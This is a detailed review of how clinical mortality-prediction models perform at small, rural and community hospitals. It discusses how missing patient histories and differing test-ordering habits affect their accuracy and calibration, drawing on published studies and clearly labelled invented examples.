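Brown and Davis (2025), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, searched for studies of AI in rural American health care published between January 2010 and April 2025. They found 26. Only 14 of these dealt with predictive models, whatever outcome they predicted. Not all rural hospitals are small, but about two-thirds of US rural hospitals have fewer than 50 beds.

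### How small hospitals drop out of the data

Study design accounts for part of the shortage. Johnson and colleagues and Singh and colleagues chose eICU patients by nearly the same rules, so comparing their totals gives an idea of what Johnson and colleagues' 500-stay minimum removed. Singh and colleagues had 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals before narrowing the list to ten, while Johnson and colleagues had 50,106 stays at 46 hospitals. The difference is 133 hospitals with about 20,000 stays in total, or about 150 each on average. At the death rates common in this database, a hospital with 150 stays has between 6 and 14 deaths. Earlier work cited in *Evaluation of the SMS-ICU score for multicontinental use* suggests that an external validation needs 100 to 200 deaths.

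About three-quarters of the hospitals therefore had no separate test. Some of these hospitals may not be especially small, since eICU holds only a sample of each hospital's stays.

### Two community hospitals near Duke

Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, tested a mortality model at two community hospitals, 4 and 30 miles from the academic hospital where they had built it. All three belong to Duke University Health System in North Carolina. The study covers 75,247 adult admissions to any part of the hospital, not only the ICU, and 2.7% of these ended in death.

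The model predicts from what staff recorded between the patient's arrival and the order to admit. It uses 57 items, including 33 from laboratory tests and nine vital signs, but no earlier medical history. The researchers turned these into 195 inputs, such as the highest and lowest value of each test, and fitted boosted trees to admissions from October 2014 to December 2015. They let the model use missing values as information, because whether a doctor ordered a test can be a clue to the patient's condition.

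| Test patients | Death rate | AUROC (95% interval) | Precision-recall area | Positive predictive value at 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic hospital, 2014–2015 | 3.0% | 0.87 (0.83–0.89) | 0.29 | 12% |
| Academic hospital, 2018 | 2.7% | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) | 0.17 | 9.8% |
| Community hospital B, 2018 | 1.8% | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.22 | 8.0% |
| Community hospital C, 2018 | 2.1% | 0.84 (0.80–0.89) | 0.13 | 9.1% |
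| Academic hospital, live data, 2019 | 1.6% | 0.86 (0.83–0.90) | 0.14 | 8.5% |

The model ranked patients by risk of death about as well at the community hospitals as at the academic one. Hospital C had only 84 deaths, so its confidence interval is wide enough to include a loss of several hundredths in discrimination.

The precision-recall area is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing gives a value equal to the death rate, not 0.5, so the measure tends to be lower where deaths are rarer. The academic hospital's own figure had dropped to 0.17 by 2018 and was 0.14 on live data in 2019, so most of the fall from 0.29 to 0.13 came with the passage of time. Fewer deaths don't fully explain the academic hospital's drop, since its death rate fell only from 3.0% to 2.7% by 2018. Relative to the death rate, hospital C's figure was about the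 same as the academic hospital's in 2018 (six times random guessing), and hospital B's was about twice as high.

Alarms were still more often false at the community hospitals. At a threshold that would catch 60% of deaths at hospital B, about 23 of every 25 flagged patients would survive. The published figures imply that the model would flag about 13% of survivors at either community hospital and 15% at the academic hospital in 2018. The positive predictive values were therefore lower at the community hospitals because a smaller share of their patients died, not because the model ranked patients less well.

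This was a lenient test. The health system had adopted a single Epic record system in 2013, so the model's data at every site were similar to those it was trained on. Brajer and colleagues also found that 1.2% of the patients in the training set appeared in hospital B's test set. Because the academic hospital supplied 31,003 patients and hospital B only 5,613, the overlap could be nearly 7% of hospital B's patients.

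The team had to match many old data names to new ones before the model could run on live records at the academic hospital. A hospital with a different record system would face more work. The team ran the model live only at the academic hospital, and their published calibration plot covers only that hospital's 2014–2015 patients, so it is unknown whether the predicted risks were accurate at the community hospitals.

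Hospital C is a community hospital, but not a very small one. It admitted 4,086 adults in six months, while a 25-bed hospital that was always full, with an average stay of three days, would admit about 1,500 in that time. A 25-bed hospital may also run fewer tests before admitting someone, and the model depends on those tests. Among the academic hospital's patients, at one threshold, the model flagged 57% of those who died when their data were complete, but 33% when vital signs, laboratory results or medication data were missing.

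Brajer and colleagues conclude that a model from one academic hospital can work well at community hospitals in the same system. Their AUROCs support this but are much weaker evidence about how the model would perform at an independent rural hospital. The researchers call for tests in more distant regions.

### Two rural hospitals in Tennessee

*Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) examines smaller sites in a hospital network in Middle Tennessee. The network has one urban academic centre and two satellite hospitals in mostly rural communities, both eligible for federal rural health funding. All three use the LACE+ index, which scores a patient's risk of unplanned readmission or death within 30 days of discharge. The researchers checked its predictions only against readmissions, so the results are only indirect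 evidence about mortality models.

LACE+ ranked patients poorly at all three hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.63 at the academic centre, 0.68 at one rural hospital and 0.56 at the other. The lowest figure is based on about 4,300 predictions over more than three years. If one patient in ten was readmitted, chance would usually move that figure by no more than 0.03 up or down, so the poor performance there is probably real. But LACE+ did better at the other rural hospital than at the academic centre, which suggests that shared models don't always perform worse in rural hospitals.

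The rural sites did less well on calibration. Brown and colleagues recalibrated the score on one year's patients and tested it on the next year's. Calibration was worse at both rural hospitals than at the academic centre when they used a correction fitted at the centre. Pooling patients from all three sites barely helped, because the academic centre supplied 88% to 97% of them and so determined the result. Corrections fitted to each rural hospital's own patients came closer to the ideal but varied more from year to year.

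The researchers also applied a published guideline for how many patients a reliable recalibration needs.

| Hospital | Patients needed | Average available per year of data | Predictions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic centre | 14,244 | 42,303 | 46,135 |
| Larger rural hospital | 16,461 | 3,187 | 4,673 |
| Smaller rural hospital | 15,299 | 905 | 1,584 |

The yearly averages are somewhat too low because the 2021 data began in August. Even at its 2024 rate, though, the smaller rural hospital would need nearly ten years to collect enough patients to meet the guideline, and by then the earliest data would be out of date. Local recalibration can still help with fewer patients, since the local corrections improved calibration overall, but the result for any one year is unpredictable.

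In 2025 the team released an earlier version of the paper, *Rural Medical Centers Struggle to Produce Well-Calibrated Clinical Prediction Models*. Its abstract links several factors associated with rurality to poor calibration. This is very weak evidence because, with only three hospitals, almost anything that distinguishes the two rural ones from the urban one will show such a link. The abstract of the 2026 version does not mention the link.

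### ICU deaths by number of beds

The second experiment by Brown and colleagues concerns mortality and comes closest to measuring the effect of hospital size. They sorted eICU hospitals in each region into four groups by number of beds, from more than 500 down to fewer than 100. Grouping them made it possible to include hospitals too small to test alone, some with under 200 patients. They trained boosted trees to predict death in the ICU from the APACHE IV inputs, using 2014 patients from the largest hospitals. They then tested the model on 2015 patients from all four groups.

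The paper's results identify the groups by number, not size. In the table below, the groups are assumed to run from largest to smallest, as the order of their description implies. The last column is derived from the published calibration intercepts.

| Region and group | AUROC | Calibration slope | Actual risk when the model predicts 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| South, largest hospitals | 0.85 | 0.79 | 41% |
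| South, smallest hospitals | 0.84 | 0.84 | 44% |
| Northeast, largest hospitals | 0.81 | 0.57 | 36% |
| Northeast, smallest hospitals | 0.79 | 0.54 | 30% |

AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.02 lower in the smallest hospitals than in the largest. The smallest northeastern group had 1,136 test stays, probably with no more than about 100 deaths, which is too few to distinguish an AUROC of 0.79 from one of 0.81.

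Calibration was poor at hospitals of every size. In the South, it was slightly better at the smallest hospitals than at the largest. In the Northeast, the model badly overestimated high risks even at the largest hospitals, although the researchers had calibrated it on separate patients from those same hospitals a year earlier. Hospital size cannot explain that error, but part of the reason may be that the northeastern model was trained on far fewer patients (the largest hospitals there had 6,040 stays in 2014, compared with 20,144 in the South).

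These results are reassuring about small hospitals as a group, but less so about any one of them, because a pooled AUROC of 0.84 could come from hospitals with AUROCs as different as 0.75 and 0.90. Remote staff also helped monitor ICU patients at all of these hospitals, so they may resemble large hospitals more than an isolated rural hospital does.

### Can invented patients make up for missing ones?

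Brown and colleagues used the same eICU groups to test whether synthetic data could make up for the shortage of patients. Synthetic data generation fits a model to real patient records and then produces artificial records with similar patterns. A hospital can add these to its own records until it has enough for recalibration. The team tried two kinds of neural network and a simpler statistical method. They scored each correction by how far the resulting calibration intercept and slope were from their ideal values of 0 and 1, so a lower score is better.

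| Source of the correction | South, smallest hospitals | Northeast, smallest hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Largest hospitals' patients | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Real patients from all four groups | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Local patients only | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Local patients, with some copied | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Local and synthetic patients (best neural network listed) | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Local and synthetic patients (simpler method) | 1.09 | 2.40 |

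The paper's abstract overstates the results when it describes neural networks as the most effective way to improve calibration in this experiment. In the South, synthetic patients halved the error of a purely local correction, but the result was still almost twice as far from the ideal as the correction taken from the largest hospitals, which required no local work. In the Northeast, the best single neural network did no better than using the local patients alone. The researchers report that a mixture of synthetic and copied records did best for the smallest hospitals there, while real local records, copied or not, were best for the two middle groups.

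Copying a hospital's records adds no new patients, and it hardly changes the scores in the table. A network trained only on a small hospital's records has the same limitation. But the networks in the table were trained on all four groups, so any improvement probably came from information about patients elsewhere. Pooling the real records uses that information more directly, and it worked better in the South. Privacy rules or a lack of partners may prevent a hospital from pooling, however.

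The team then repeated the experiment with individual hospitals chosen at random, but only from those with at least 500 training stays, which again excluded the smallest ones. In the Northeast, one of the neural networks brought two of the three satellite hospitals slightly closer to ideal calibration than local data did (from 0.38 to 0.31 and from 0.78 to 0.70). In the South, the same method made calibration much worse at two of the three (from 0.32 to 0.74 and from 0.58 to 1.17). A small hospital could not easily know in advance which result to expect.

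### Larger losses in Brooklyn and Seoul

Two studies found bigger differences between hospitals, but neither is evidence about small sites. Major and Aphinyanaphongs (2020), in *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model*, used 128,941 admissions to three hospitals of NYU Langone Health in New York. Their model predicts death or entry into hospice care (care for people near the end of life) within 60 days of admission. Its AUROC was 0.838 in Brooklyn and 0.889 at the two Manhattan hospitals combined, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

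Brooklyn had 17,643 admissions in the 2017 test data alone, so it is not a small hospital. Unlike the other hospitals, it had joined the shared record system only in August 2016. It therefore supplied just under 10% of the training admissions but 38% of the test admissions. The model also relies on the previous year's records, and at the start of 2017 the shared system held less than five months of records from Brooklyn. Because the training data included some Brooklyn patients, this was not a full external validation, and the model might have performed worse at a hospital that had contributed no data.

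The gap mattered little for the intended use. The researchers wanted to prompt conversations about end-of-life care only for patients at very high risk, so they chose a threshold at which three out of four flagged patients would die or enter hospice within 60 days. Near that threshold, the model did about equally well in Brooklyn and Manhattan. Because the threshold was so high, the model caught only 4.6% of the deaths. In nine months of live use across the three sites, it flagged 104 of 41,728 predictions. Of the 77 flags that came at a useful time, 50 (65%) were correct.

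Choi, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Mortality prediction of patients in intensive care units using machine learning algorithms*, found a far worse loss between two university hospitals in Seoul. Both are large by most standards. One has more than 2,000 beds and the other about 800, including over 40 for adult intensive care. The researchers trained models on 70 inputs at each hospital, using records of 85,146 ICU patients in total. The best models had AUROCs of 0.977 at the larger hospital and 0.955 at the smaller. When the researchers tested each model at the other hospital, the AUROC fell to 0.654 for the larger hospital's model and 0.586 for the smaller hospital's model. SAPS-3, which had not been refitted to either hospital, scored 0.773 and 0.798.

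Choi and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in patients and in how the two hospitals work, and recommend training a model at each hospital. The patients did differ, with 17.4% dying at the smaller hospital and 11.8% at the larger, but the records seem to have differed too. In the paper's data, 66% of patients recorded as having a cardiac arrest around ICU admission died at the smaller hospital, compared with only 14% at the larger, which is slightly above the larger hospital's overall death rate. Cardiac arrest is unlikely to have added so little risk of death at one university hospital, so the entry probably meant different things at the two hospitals, even though the data came through a shared research portal.

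The models also used treatments as inputs, such as antibiotics and mechanical ventilation, which depend on local practice. AUROCs above 0.95 from first-day data are unusually high and may mean that the models had learned local habits that indicated who would die. Those habits would not help predict deaths at another hospital, whatever its size. Accuracy fell slightly more when a model moved from the smaller hospital to the larger one than in the other direction.

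### Is size itself the cause?

None of these studies separates the effect of hospital size from those of region, record system and patient mix. The Duke hospitals shared a region and a record system, but only two were community sites, and these differed from the academic hospital in patients as well as size. In Tennessee, the small hospitals were also the rural ones, in poorer areas, and had little influence on the pooled correction. Brooklyn's late move to the record system and Seoul's inconsistent data explain the losses there better than the number of beds does.

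The cleanest comparison is between the eICU groups, because Brown and colleagues compared hospitals of different sizes within one region and one monitoring programme. But they did not match the groups on illness or teaching status.

Hospitals' data also differ for reasons other than hospital size. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* covers 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and reports significant data shifts associated with hospital type, patients' demographics, where they were admitted from and which laboratory tests they had. A small hospital may differ in all of these from the hospital where a model was developed, so its bed count alone gives little idea of how well the model will work there.

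## Why do some models need a patient's earlier records, and what happens to new patients?

Hospitals also differ in how much of each patient's medical history they have on record. This matters little for a model that uses only data from the first hours of an ICU stay, because a first-time patient has the same monitors and blood tests as someone the hospital has treated for 20 years. A model that also uses earlier records has much less information about the first-time patient and may underestimate that patient's risk.

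### How a patient's past becomes model inputs

To build such a model, developers first choose how far back to search a patient's records, often a year or more. Software then searches this look-back period for diagnosis codes, past admissions, prescribed medicines and earlier test results.

Medical records contain too many codes to use one by one, so developers group them. *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records* (Estiri, Strasser and colleagues, 2021) started with more than 53,100 distinct diagnosis and medication entries from a Boston hospital network. An algorithm picked out the 1,000 most useful, and a clinician used these to define 46 conditions, such as heart failure. A medicine could stand in for a diagnosis, so a patient taking levothyroxine counted as having an underactive thyroid. The model's inputs were age, sex, race, ethnicity and a yes or no for each condition.

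Yes-or-no inputs leave out how recent an illness was. *Optimized diagnosis-based comorbidity measures for all-cause mortality prediction* (Aronsson Dannewitz, Svennblad and colleagues, 2022) linked 230,056 Swedish ICU admissions to five years of earlier hospital diagnoses in 36 disease groups. The most useful input was the time since the patient's last hospital stay for each disease, and once the model had this, the number of stays added nothing.

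Many of the models in the earlier sections, such as those from Duke and Seoul, need little or no patient history. They can still lose accuracy at a new hospital, but not because a patient has no earlier records there.

### What history adds to accuracy

The longest look-back period in this literature is 23 years, in *Survival prediction in intensive-care units based on aggregation of long-term disease history* (Nielsen, Thorsen-Meyer and colleagues, 2019). The study took the histories of 231,633 ICU patients from a Danish national registry of coded diagnoses from hospitals across the country. The researchers trained neural networks on look-back periods from one month to the full 23 years. Accuracy stopped improving at about five years with 21 broad disease categories and at about ten years with 227 narrower ones.

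They then combined ten years of history with measurements from the first 24 hours in the ICU, using 10,368 admissions at three hospitals. *The performance of acute versus antecedent patient characteristics for 1-year mortality prediction* (Kerckhoffs, Brinkman and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison on 400,248 Dutch ICU admissions, with a much shorter history consisting of seven chronic conditions.

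| Study and outcome | AUROC, acute illness | AUROC, history with age and sex | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and colleagues, death in hospital | 0.742 (SAPS II) | 0.732 | 0.792 |
| Nielsen and colleagues, death within 90 days | 0.735 (SAPS II) | 0.731 | 0.787 |
| Kerckhoffs and colleagues, death in hospital | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Kerckhoffs and colleagues, death within a year | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

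In Denmark, a patient's history, age and sex predicted death in hospital about as well as SAPS II did, and the combined model scored 0.05 higher. Not all of that gain comes from history, because the combined model also used the measurements behind APACHE II, the length of the hospital stay before intensive care and a code for the hospital. Its weights were also fitted to Danish patients. Nielsen and colleagues did not fit a network to the acute measurements alone, so the contribution of history can't be separated from the rest.

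The Dutch comparison is cleaner because Kerckhoffs and colleagues fitted all three models to the same admissions. Adding age, sex and seven chronic conditions to the acute data raised the AUROC by only 0.01 for death in hospital and by 0.04 for death within a year. Some of that gain must come from age, so the chronic conditions probably added even less, though a fuller history might add more.

History matters more for patients who stay longer. Among Dutch patients who spent at least seven days in the ICU, age, sex and chronic illness predicted death in hospital slightly better than the acute data from admission (0.66 against 0.64), though neither did well. These patients made up 7.8% of admissions but used more than half of all bed days. In Sweden, history helped distinguish the risks of patients with similar acute scores. Among patients aged 61 to 65 in the fifth of ten SAPS-3 bands, one-year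 survival was 88.8% in the quarter with the lowest history-based risk and 71.7% in the quarter with the highest.

The Danish model used long patient histories but still lost accuracy at a fourth hospital in the same region, where its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.733, down from 0.792. Every patient in that test had registry data, so missing history can't explain the loss. One possible cause is the hospital code, which was among the ten most important inputs but which the researchers had to leave blank for the new hospital.

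### How new patients drop out of the data

Developers often remove patients with short records before they fit a model. Estiri and colleagues studied a Boston network of ten hospitals with more than 3,400 beds, which had 24,215 patients with confirmed COVID-19 between March and November 2020. They kept only patients whose first and last earlier records were at least a year apart, which removed 7,506 patients (31%) and left 16,709.

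The rule is a rough test of whether a history is complete. A patient with two minor visits 13 months apart would pass, but a patient the network had treated intensively for heart failure over the previous eight months would not. The model's AUROC was 0.898 on held-out patients, but they had all passed the same rule, so that figure does not measure how well the model works for the 31%. The researchers also did not test the model at other institutions.

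Denmark's national registry makes such exclusions less common but does not end them. Nielsen and colleagues removed 1,168 of 19,543 ICU records (6%) at the three original hospitals because the patients had no registry data. At the fourth hospital, used for external validation, they removed 494 of 2,649 (19%) for the same reason. The validation therefore left out the patients for whom a history-based model would have had the most difficulty.

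Other Danish studies exclude similar people using different rules. *Discrete-time survival analysis in the critically ill*, which describes a later ICU model, left out patients without a national identification number because their outcomes were unavailable. *One-year mortality among Danish intensive care patients with acute kidney injury*, which is not a prediction study, required patients to have lived in the region for a year so that earlier laboratory results would exist. Both rules exclude foreign visitors, and the residence rule also excludes people who have recently moved to the area.

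Excluding patients with incomplete records biases the sample. Weber, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"*, tested 16 such filters on the records of 12 million patients at seven US health systems, and on a separate insurance database of 7 million people. In the insurance data, most filters favoured people who were older and more often female. Some also removed many people whose data were complete, since a healthy person who rarely sees a doctor has a short record with nothing missing.

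Sicker patients generate more data, so requiring a minimum amount of data selects for sicker patients. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) measured this in *Hidden in plain sight*, using the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Anaesthetists grade patients by general health. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had five times as many days with laboratory results and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders as the healthy patients in class 1.

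The filters can also change a dataset's racial make-up. In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) applied 19 filters to four large databases. Requiring a year of observation kept 43% of patients at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and 57% at Columbia University in New York. At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of white patients. These databases include people who had very little contact with the hospital, so losses among inpatients would probably be smaller.

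### When an empty record looks like good health

A hospital can't exclude new patients when it uses a model, so the software has to fill in their history. Usually, it treats patients as not having a disease if no diagnosis is recorded. Estiri and colleagues did this even for patients with a year of records, because they couldn't estimate which diagnoses were missing.

In an invented example, two patients have the same physiology and the same heart disease, which adds 1.2 to the log-odds of death. The hospital has treated one of them before, but the other is new and has no diagnosis on file.

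| | Known patient | New patient |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from physiology and age | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| Added for recorded heart disease | 1.20 | 0 |
| Total log-odds | −0.79 | −1.99 |
| Predicted risk of death | 31% | 12% |

Both patients have a true risk of 31%. If the ward acts on predicted risks above 20%, staff get an alarm for the known patient but not for the new one.

The error also affects calibration. Suppose 100 new patients have this physiology and 40 of them have heart disease. The model predicts 12 deaths, but about 20 will occur (12.5 among the 40 with heart disease and 7.2 among the other 60), so the SMR is 1.6.

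Including new patients in the development data helps only partly, because the risk associated with a blank then depends on how many patients are new. Suppose 40% of all patients have heart disease and 10% of the development hospital's patients are new. Patients there with no recorded heart disease have an average risk of about 13%, which the model learns. At a hospital where half the patients are new, patients with the same blank have an average risk of about 17%, so the model would underestimate deaths there even if the two hospitals' patients were equally ill.

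Real records have large gaps. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, compared records from a Florida research network with claims to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. On average, the network's records captured 20% of a patient's visits and admissions, even after the researchers excluded patients with none captured. For privately insured patients in a Louisiana network, the average was 31%.

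Lee and colleagues also calculated, with and without the claims, the Charlson index, which gives points for chronic diseases. When calculated from the network's data alone, the index was an average of 2.24 points too low for patients with less than 10% of their care on record and 0.34 points too low for those with at least 80% on record.

Predictions of death are also worse for patients with incomplete records. *The Impact of Longitudinal Data-Completeness of Electronic Health Record Data* (2023) tested a chronic-illness score on patients aged 65 and over in North Carolina, using an algorithm to estimate how complete each patient's records were. The score's AUROC for death within a year was 0.583 in the quarter of patients with the least complete records and 0.739 in the quarter with the most complete. In the most complete quarter, the score did about as well with health records alone as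 with health records and insurance claims together.

*The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling* (Kar, Bessette and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap in machine-learning models. The researchers trained models in one Massachusetts network and tested them in another, using patients aged 65 and over with cardiovascular conditions. The AUROC for death within a year was 0.849 for the 20% of patients with the most complete records and 0.743 for the rest. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to diagnoses made elsewhere, which the software counts as absent.

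That is a plausible cause, but neither study proves it, because the groups contain different people. In the second Massachusetts network, 4.5% of the patients with the most complete records died within a year, compared with 9.1% of the rest. The algorithm that sorted the patients uses signs of routine care, such as check-ups, screening tests and repeated visits to the same doctor. People who get such care may be healthier, and their deaths may be easier to predict. Neither study covers intensive care, where acute measurements would make up for some of the missing history.

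Patients with incomplete records can have a higher death rate even though sicker patients have more data, because the amount of data in a record is different from the share of a patient's care that it covers. Someone with cancer may have a long record at a specialist centre and an almost empty one at the local hospital. An empty record can belong to a very healthy person or a very sick one, so a model should not treat it as a sign of either.

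### Separate equations and a "no history" input

One remedy is to fit different equations for patients with and without earlier admissions. *Mortality predictions on admission as a context for organizing care activities* (2013) describes a rule built this way from 56,003 adult admissions to a community-based hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The rule uses 24 inputs to predict death within 30 days. It looks back 12 months for earlier stays in the same health system, which about 35% of the patients had. There are four equations, one each for men and women with and without earlier stays. They use the same inputs but weight them differently, so age or a blood test can count for more when the patient has no earlier stay.

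The rule transferred well. Its AUROC was 0.876 on the original patients, 0.885 at the same hospital a year later and 0.883 at a second hospital, where the death rate was 8.0% instead of 5.0%. Predicted risks matched actual deaths at most risk levels but were slightly too low for the patients at highest risk. This is good evidence that a model can use patients' earlier records and still work at another hospital.

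The evidence that the separate equations were responsible is weaker. The study did not compare them with a single equation, and its AUROCs combine patients with and without earlier stays, so poor results for new patients could go unnoticed. The two hospitals also belonged to the same parent company and shared some specialists. "No earlier stay" covers both healthy local people and sick people treated elsewhere, so the weights might not suit a hospital with a different mix.

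A simpler option is to add one input that marks patients with no history on file. In the invented example, this input would add about 0.6 to the log-odds of every new patient, raising the predicted risk from 12% to about 20%. The model would then predict the right number of deaths among the 100 new patients. But it would still give them all the same risk, because the new input doesn't show which of them have heart disease. The true risk is 31% for those with heart disease and 12% for the others.

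Developers also need new patients in their data to learn how much weight to give the marker. The Boston study removed new patients, so it could not have learned this. The marker must also distinguish a patient with no records from one whose long record shows no disease, and many patients fall in between.

Lee and colleagues built a tool that sorts records into more and less complete, which could supply a more refined marker. Its AUROC was 0.77 in Florida. Among patients with fairly complete records, it at first misclassified the records of 60% of Hispanic patients as incomplete, compared with 35% of white patients. An adjustment brought these error rates closer together, to 46% and 50% respectively, but raised the rate for white patients. The researchers excluded anyone with less than 12 months of data, so the tool has not been tested on new patients.

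### Asking the patient or another provider

Staff can also take the history themselves. If a nurse asks the new patient in the example about heart disease and enters the answer, the predicted risk rises from 12% to the correct 31%. This works best for models with a short list of conditions, such as APACHE II and SAPS II. Kerckhoffs and colleagues recommend gathering background information early in an ICU stay, especially for patients who are slow to recover.

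Some ICU patients, however, can't describe their medical history. In the Dutch data, 40% were on a ventilator at admission, so staff would have to rely on relatives, a family doctor or a medicine list. No one can reconstruct ten years of dated diagnosis codes at the bedside. A model trained on codes may also give the wrong weight to conditions that patients report, because a coded diagnosis often means the illness was serious enough to need treatment at that hospital. None of these studies compared predictions from bedside histories with predictions from codes for the same patients.

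Record exchange, in which one provider retrieves a patient's file from another, could supply the codes themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest using it to fill gaps. Kar and colleagues discuss linking records to insurance claims, but note that privacy rules and data agreements often prevent it. The North Carolina results suggest that fuller records would help, though they come from comparing different patients rather than adding the missing data to the same patients' files. None of these studies tested a mortality model with live record exchange.

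Even a shared record system takes time to build up patients' histories, as it did after the Brooklyn hospital joined NYU Langone's system. A small hospital that joins a larger network could likewise have little history in the shared system for patients it has treated for decades.

The safest choice for predicting death in hospital may be a model without a look-back period. In the Dutch results, removing the patient's history along with age and sex lowered AUROC by about 0.01, and this model would still use age and sex. A fuller history might improve accuracy more, but the Danish study can't show by how much. A hospital could also use a history-based model for patients with long records and a model based on acute data for everyone else, if it checks the calibration of each.

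### When history is most of the prediction

A clinic has fewer alternatives to earlier records, because most of its patients have no acute measurements. The Elders Risk Assessment is a score for older people that software calculates from the health record. Herasevich, Minteer and colleagues (2024), in *Individualized prediction of critical illness in older adults*, tested it on 12,885 patients aged 65 and over who had primary care visits at Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota. Within a year, 11.3% of them died or were admitted to an ICU. The score predicted this combined outcome with an AUROC of 0.84, and the researchers suggest trying preventive measures at a score of 9.

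This is a strong result for a score that needs no new tests, but it comes from a single large centre where 94% of the patients were white. The study does not measure how well the score predicts death alone. At least a quarter of the patients scored 0 or lower. At a clinic with many new patients, some low scores would reflect short records rather than good health.

Age can also account for much of the accuracy of such scores. The Boston COVID-19 model used only demographics and earlier records, and age was by far its strongest input. Its AUROC was 0.898 across all adults, but 0.789 among patients aged 45 to 65, 0.753 among those aged 65 to 85 and 0.685 among those over 85. A clinic knows every new patient's age, so a history-based score would still have some value at a first visit. Staff could make the score more accurate by entering the patient's main illnesses and recent hospital stays before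 calculating it.

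## How do differences in record-keeping change what a model sees?

A patient's record can lack current measurements as well as history. A laboratory result exists only if someone ordered the test, and a temperature appears only if a nurse or a device entered it. The record therefore reflects what staff did as well as the patient's condition. A model that learns from both can lose accuracy at a hospital where staff order tests or record measurements differently, even if the patients are equally ill.

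Staff take some measurements for every patient and others for almost none. All 707 patients in *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) had a blood pressure reading. But 57% had no result for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, and 99% had none for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation.

### Why a test order predicts death

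Doctors order more tests when they are worried about a patient, so an order reflects some of their judgement whatever the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured this in 669,452 people, including outpatients, who visited two large Boston hospitals within one year, and checked who was still alive about three years later. Even after adjusting for age, sex and race, they found that whether a patient had a test on record was associated with survival for 233 of 272 common laboratory tests. Having the test was associated with a higher risk of death for 211 of these tests and a lower risk for 22, such as those common in routine check-ups.

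About a third of the patients had a white blood cell count. From the published figures, we can calculate that 7.1% of them died, compared with 3.9% of the other patients. Survival also varied with the hour of the test. It was 85.4% among patients with a normal count at 4 am, but 93.0% among those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% among those with an abnormally high count at that hour. Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Whether the patient was in hospital at the time accounted for only part of the pattern.

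For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did. That comparison used one test at a time, along with age, sex and race. Timing would add less to a model with dozens of results.

Two later studies found the same kind of signal in intensive care. In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) replaced the results of 36 laboratory tests with flags showing whether each test was done. The flags alone predicted death within 30 days of leaving the ICU with an AUROC of 0.68. Adding them to the test results raised AUROC by at most 0.043.

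Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, predicted ICU death within the next 12 hours from how often staff measured each item and how many hours passed without a reading. The AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.85 using the measured values and 0.86 using both, so most of the information in the measurement pattern was already in the values.

These studies are good evidence that the signal exists. But all three used data from Boston hospitals, and both ICU studies used MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC database, so they are weak evidence that the signal means the same thing elsewhere.

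### The same patients under different testing habits

An invented example shows how the signal can fail. A hospital network tests lactate in 30% of its patients. Of those tested, 20% die, compared with 4% of the untested, so the overall death rate is 8.8%. Suppose a model uses only whether lactate was tested, and other hospitals with identical patients adopt it. One of them tests the same 30% plus a further 30% of its patients, whose death rate is 4%.

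| Hospital | Average predicted risk | Actual death rate | SMR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, tests 30% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Tests 60% | 13.6% | 8.8% | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Tests everyone | 20% | 8.8% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Tests no one | 4% | 8.8% | 2.20 | 0.50 |

The hospital that tests everyone appears to have excellent care, and the one that tests no one appears to have terrible care. Recalibration could correct the average predicted risk at both, but it could not restore the ranking of patients by risk, because all patients within each hospital have the same flag.

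Real models have other inputs, including the lactate result itself, so their errors should be smaller. The example also shows that the error at a small hospital can go in either direction. The model will underestimate deaths if the hospital has no lactate analyser and overestimate them if a protocol requires the test for every admission.

### Do measurement patterns help at other hospitals?

Pike (2026) tested this directly in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* by training models on 7,762 Boston patients from MIMIC-III who were still in the ICU after 48 hours. The simplest model used mainly the latest values. A second added trends and variability, and a third also included when and how often measurements were taken.

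| Inputs | AUROC, later patients at the same hospital | AUROC, 204 eICU hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Adding trends and variability | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Adding timing and frequency | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends helped in both places. Timing and frequency helped only in Boston, although the harm elsewhere was tiny on average. When Pike gave every eICU hospital equal weight, regardless of its number of patients, the model with timing and frequency did slightly but clearly worse than the model without them. It did better at 57% of the 79 hospitals with the most data, but the published figures imply that it did better at only about 42% of the other 125. Because each of those 125 hospitals had so few deaths, this only weakly suggests that measurement patterns transfer less well to small sites.

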